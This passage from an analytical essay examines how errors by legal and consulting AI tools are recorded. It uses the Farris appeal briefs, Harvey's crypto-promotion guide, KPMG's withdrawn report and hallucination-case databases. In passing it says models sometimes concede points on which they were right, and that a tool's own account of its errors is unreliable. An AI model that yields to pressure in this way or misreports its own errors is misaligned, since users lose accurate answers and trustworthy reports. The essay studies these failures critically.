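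Vendors have also published their own tests. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), Alexander of Thomson Reuters describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's performance on 50 complex tasks from the company's benchmark. Expert review of complete tasks is a good method, but Thomson Reuters chose the tasks and sells the product, so its test is a poor substitute for an outside evaluation.

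In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose that a better test would check whether a cited authority exists, supports the claim, applies to the facts and the jurisdiction, is current, and has the legal force the answer gives it. In their example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool could say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who relied on that answer on day 40 might give up a valid appeal. They tested their scheme on 18 answers they had written themselves, so it has not yet produced an error rate for any product.

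### A reversed precedent in an appeal brief

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described how a lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft two briefs. The client was appealing against a longer sentence for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. One brief said the court had reversed such an increase on similar facts in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld the increase in that case.

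The briefs reversed the conclusion of *Washington* and also attributed three fabricated quotations to sources they cited. The judges noted that every authority was genuine but held that this did not excuse the lawyer. They removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline.

The lawyer had worked on the first draft for six hours without catching these errors, and admitted that he had not checked it properly. The court first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". Renaming the file would have removed that clue, though the judges might still have caught the false quotations when they read the cases.

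Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, counts these kinds of error separately. Three entries show how much the mixture varies:

| Case | Invented authorities | False quotations | Misrepresented authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| *Matter of Matos* (2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

*Mata* became famous for its fictitious cases, but Charlotin also counts seven misrepresentations in it. For *Coomer*, Charlotin lists seven AI tools, including Westlaw's, but the entry doesn't show which tool made which error. *Matos* shows that a lawyer can get into trouble without inventing anything, but the tool is unidentified. Lawyers misstated cases long before they had AI, so a misrepresented case is weaker evidence of a model's error than a nonexistent one.

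### Harvey's guide to crypto promotions

In September 2026, Harvey, a widely used legal AI product, produced a 58-page working guide to the UK rules on promoting cryptoassets. Roshi Sharma, who leads a law practice for crypto businesses (Sessionize, *Roshi Sharma*), reported this in a LinkedIn post. Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT's analysis of the post in *The Harvey episode shows how a specialist legal AI can produce a...*.

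The request had named the main legislation and asked Harvey to flag anything uncertain. A review of the finished guide still found errors in many of its central topics, and ChatGPT checked several of them against the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator:

- The guide let investors in these cryptoassets certify themselves as sophisticated, under a category that does not cover such assets.
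- It said that crypto businesses registered with the FCA could approve other firms' promotions, which they cannot.
- It cited a real rule about incentives as the source of the required risk warning.
- It let a customer's order go ahead after a failed appropriateness assessment, as long as the firm gave a warning.

The third error cites a real source for the wrong thing, and the other three misstate real rules. A check for invented sources would have missed all four, though the analysis also suggests that Harvey made up some statutory references. The four errors matter because the FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) lists client categorisation and appropriateness assessments among firms' obligations, so a firm that followed the guide could have broken the rules.

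The post included a 15-page transcript and critique but not the guide itself, so outsiders can't tell how much of the guide was right. The transcript contains no reply from Harvey itself, only its tool's admission that it had made the errors and had "prioritised comprehensiveness over accuracy". Such a statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, as the experiments on unfaithful explanations showed, and models sometimes concede points on which they were right. The comparison with the FCA's handbook is better evidence, although another language model made it.

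The incident shows that the product can make these errors, but because a reader caught them, it doesn't show whether such work gets past review. Hetzscholdt's article also cites Harvey's own tests, in which Claude Opus 5 scored about 90% on one legal benchmark but completed only 11.7% of tasks without a miss on a stricter one. A 58-page guide contains hundreds of statements that could be wrong, so the stricter test is probably the better comparison.

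### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG released a report on how businesses use AI agents. It withdrew the report the following June, after several organisations said its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026). The errors therefore got through any review KPMG carried out and stayed public for about eight months.

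GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 citations and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026). Another 28 used real names of organisations or articles but had altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to verify.

The claims in the text are harder to classify. The report said that Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change bookings by itself. Sara exists, but it is a mobile assistant from 2023 that cannot handle bookings. Without a reliable citation, a reader can't tell whether a model reasoned badly from a real description of Sara, exaggerating it to suit a report about AI agents, or made up the booking feature.

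The role of AI is also an inference. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026) says only that the firm "apparently" used AI to source parts of the report, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases. But it would be unusual for a human author to fabricate details in 28 citations.

### What users can report

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people how much time AI saves them, including people whose work never becomes a scandal. But the answers can be misleading, because a scientist who accepts a wrong analysis without checking it saves more time at first than one who finds the error, and may lose far more later.

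People can't report errors they missed, so the number of errors in a survey depends on how carefully respondents check as well as on how accurate their tools are. Suppose two scientists each receive ten wrong answers from an AI tool in a year. One checks carefully and reports eight errors, while the other checks little and reports one. The second scientist's tool would look more reliable, although both tools made the same number of mistakes.

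Users' accounts are useful for showing what kinds of error occur. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. The lawyer described an answer about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not say what the tool claimed. The lawyer knew this only from reading the case.

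### The missing denominator

The *Farris* briefs and the KPMG report show that wrong AI-assisted work can get past professionals and reach the people who rely on it, but not how often this happens. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody has counted how many filings lawyers and litigants used AI for that year, so the rate is unknown. Assuming one matter per filing, it would be about 1.3% if there were 100,000 such filings and about 0.013% if there were ten million. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Harvey alone has more than 3,000 customers, so one bad guide is almost no evidence about the rest of their work.

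The recorded incidents also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show in a minute that a case does not exist, but showing that a real case doesn't support a claim requires reading it and perhaps arguing about it. Suppose 100 filings contain invented cases and another 100 misstate real ones, and opponents and judges catch 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The public record would then contain 80 filings with invented cases and 20 with misstated ones, although the two errors were equally common. The consulting reports show the same tendency. Fake citations also exposed several reports by PwC, another large consulting firm, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*.

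Better tools for checking citations could make the record more lopsided at first, or reduce the number of incidents without improving the reasoning. Checking every cited proposition in a random sample of court filings against its source would give a real error rate for each kind of mistake. Many filings are public, so such a study is feasible for legal work if the lawyers disclose whether they used AI. It would be much harder for consulting memos and laboratory notes, which outsiders seldom see.
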